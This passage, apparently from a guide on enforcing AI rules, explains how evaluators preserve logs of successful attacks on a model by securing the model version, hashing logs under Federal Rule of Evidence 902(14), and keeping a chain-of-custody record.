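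The evaluator also has to preserve the evidence. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so nobody can recreate the three successful attacks exactly, and their logs may be the only proof that they happened. Measuring the success rate again requires the same version of the model, with the same tools, settings and simulated network. Usually only the developer can keep a hosted model, so the enforcer should quickly send the developer a written demand to preserve the version it names. In US federal civil cases, judges can penalise a party for losing electronic evidence that it should have kept once it expected a lawsuit.

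To show that nobody has altered a log, the evaluator can calculate its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program derives from the file. Changing even one character of the log produces a different hash. If the evaluator prints the hash in the public summary, anyone who later receives the log can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can use this method to authenticate a copy in writing, often without testifying. A matching hash doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate when the hash was calculated, so the evaluator should calculate it as soon as the test ends.

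The evaluator and the enforcer should record everyone who has held the logs, when they received them and what they did with them. If a dangerous transcript leaks, this record narrows the search for the source. If the case goes to court and the record has a one-week gap before anyone calculated the logs' hash, the developer's lawyers will ask who could have edited the logs during that week.
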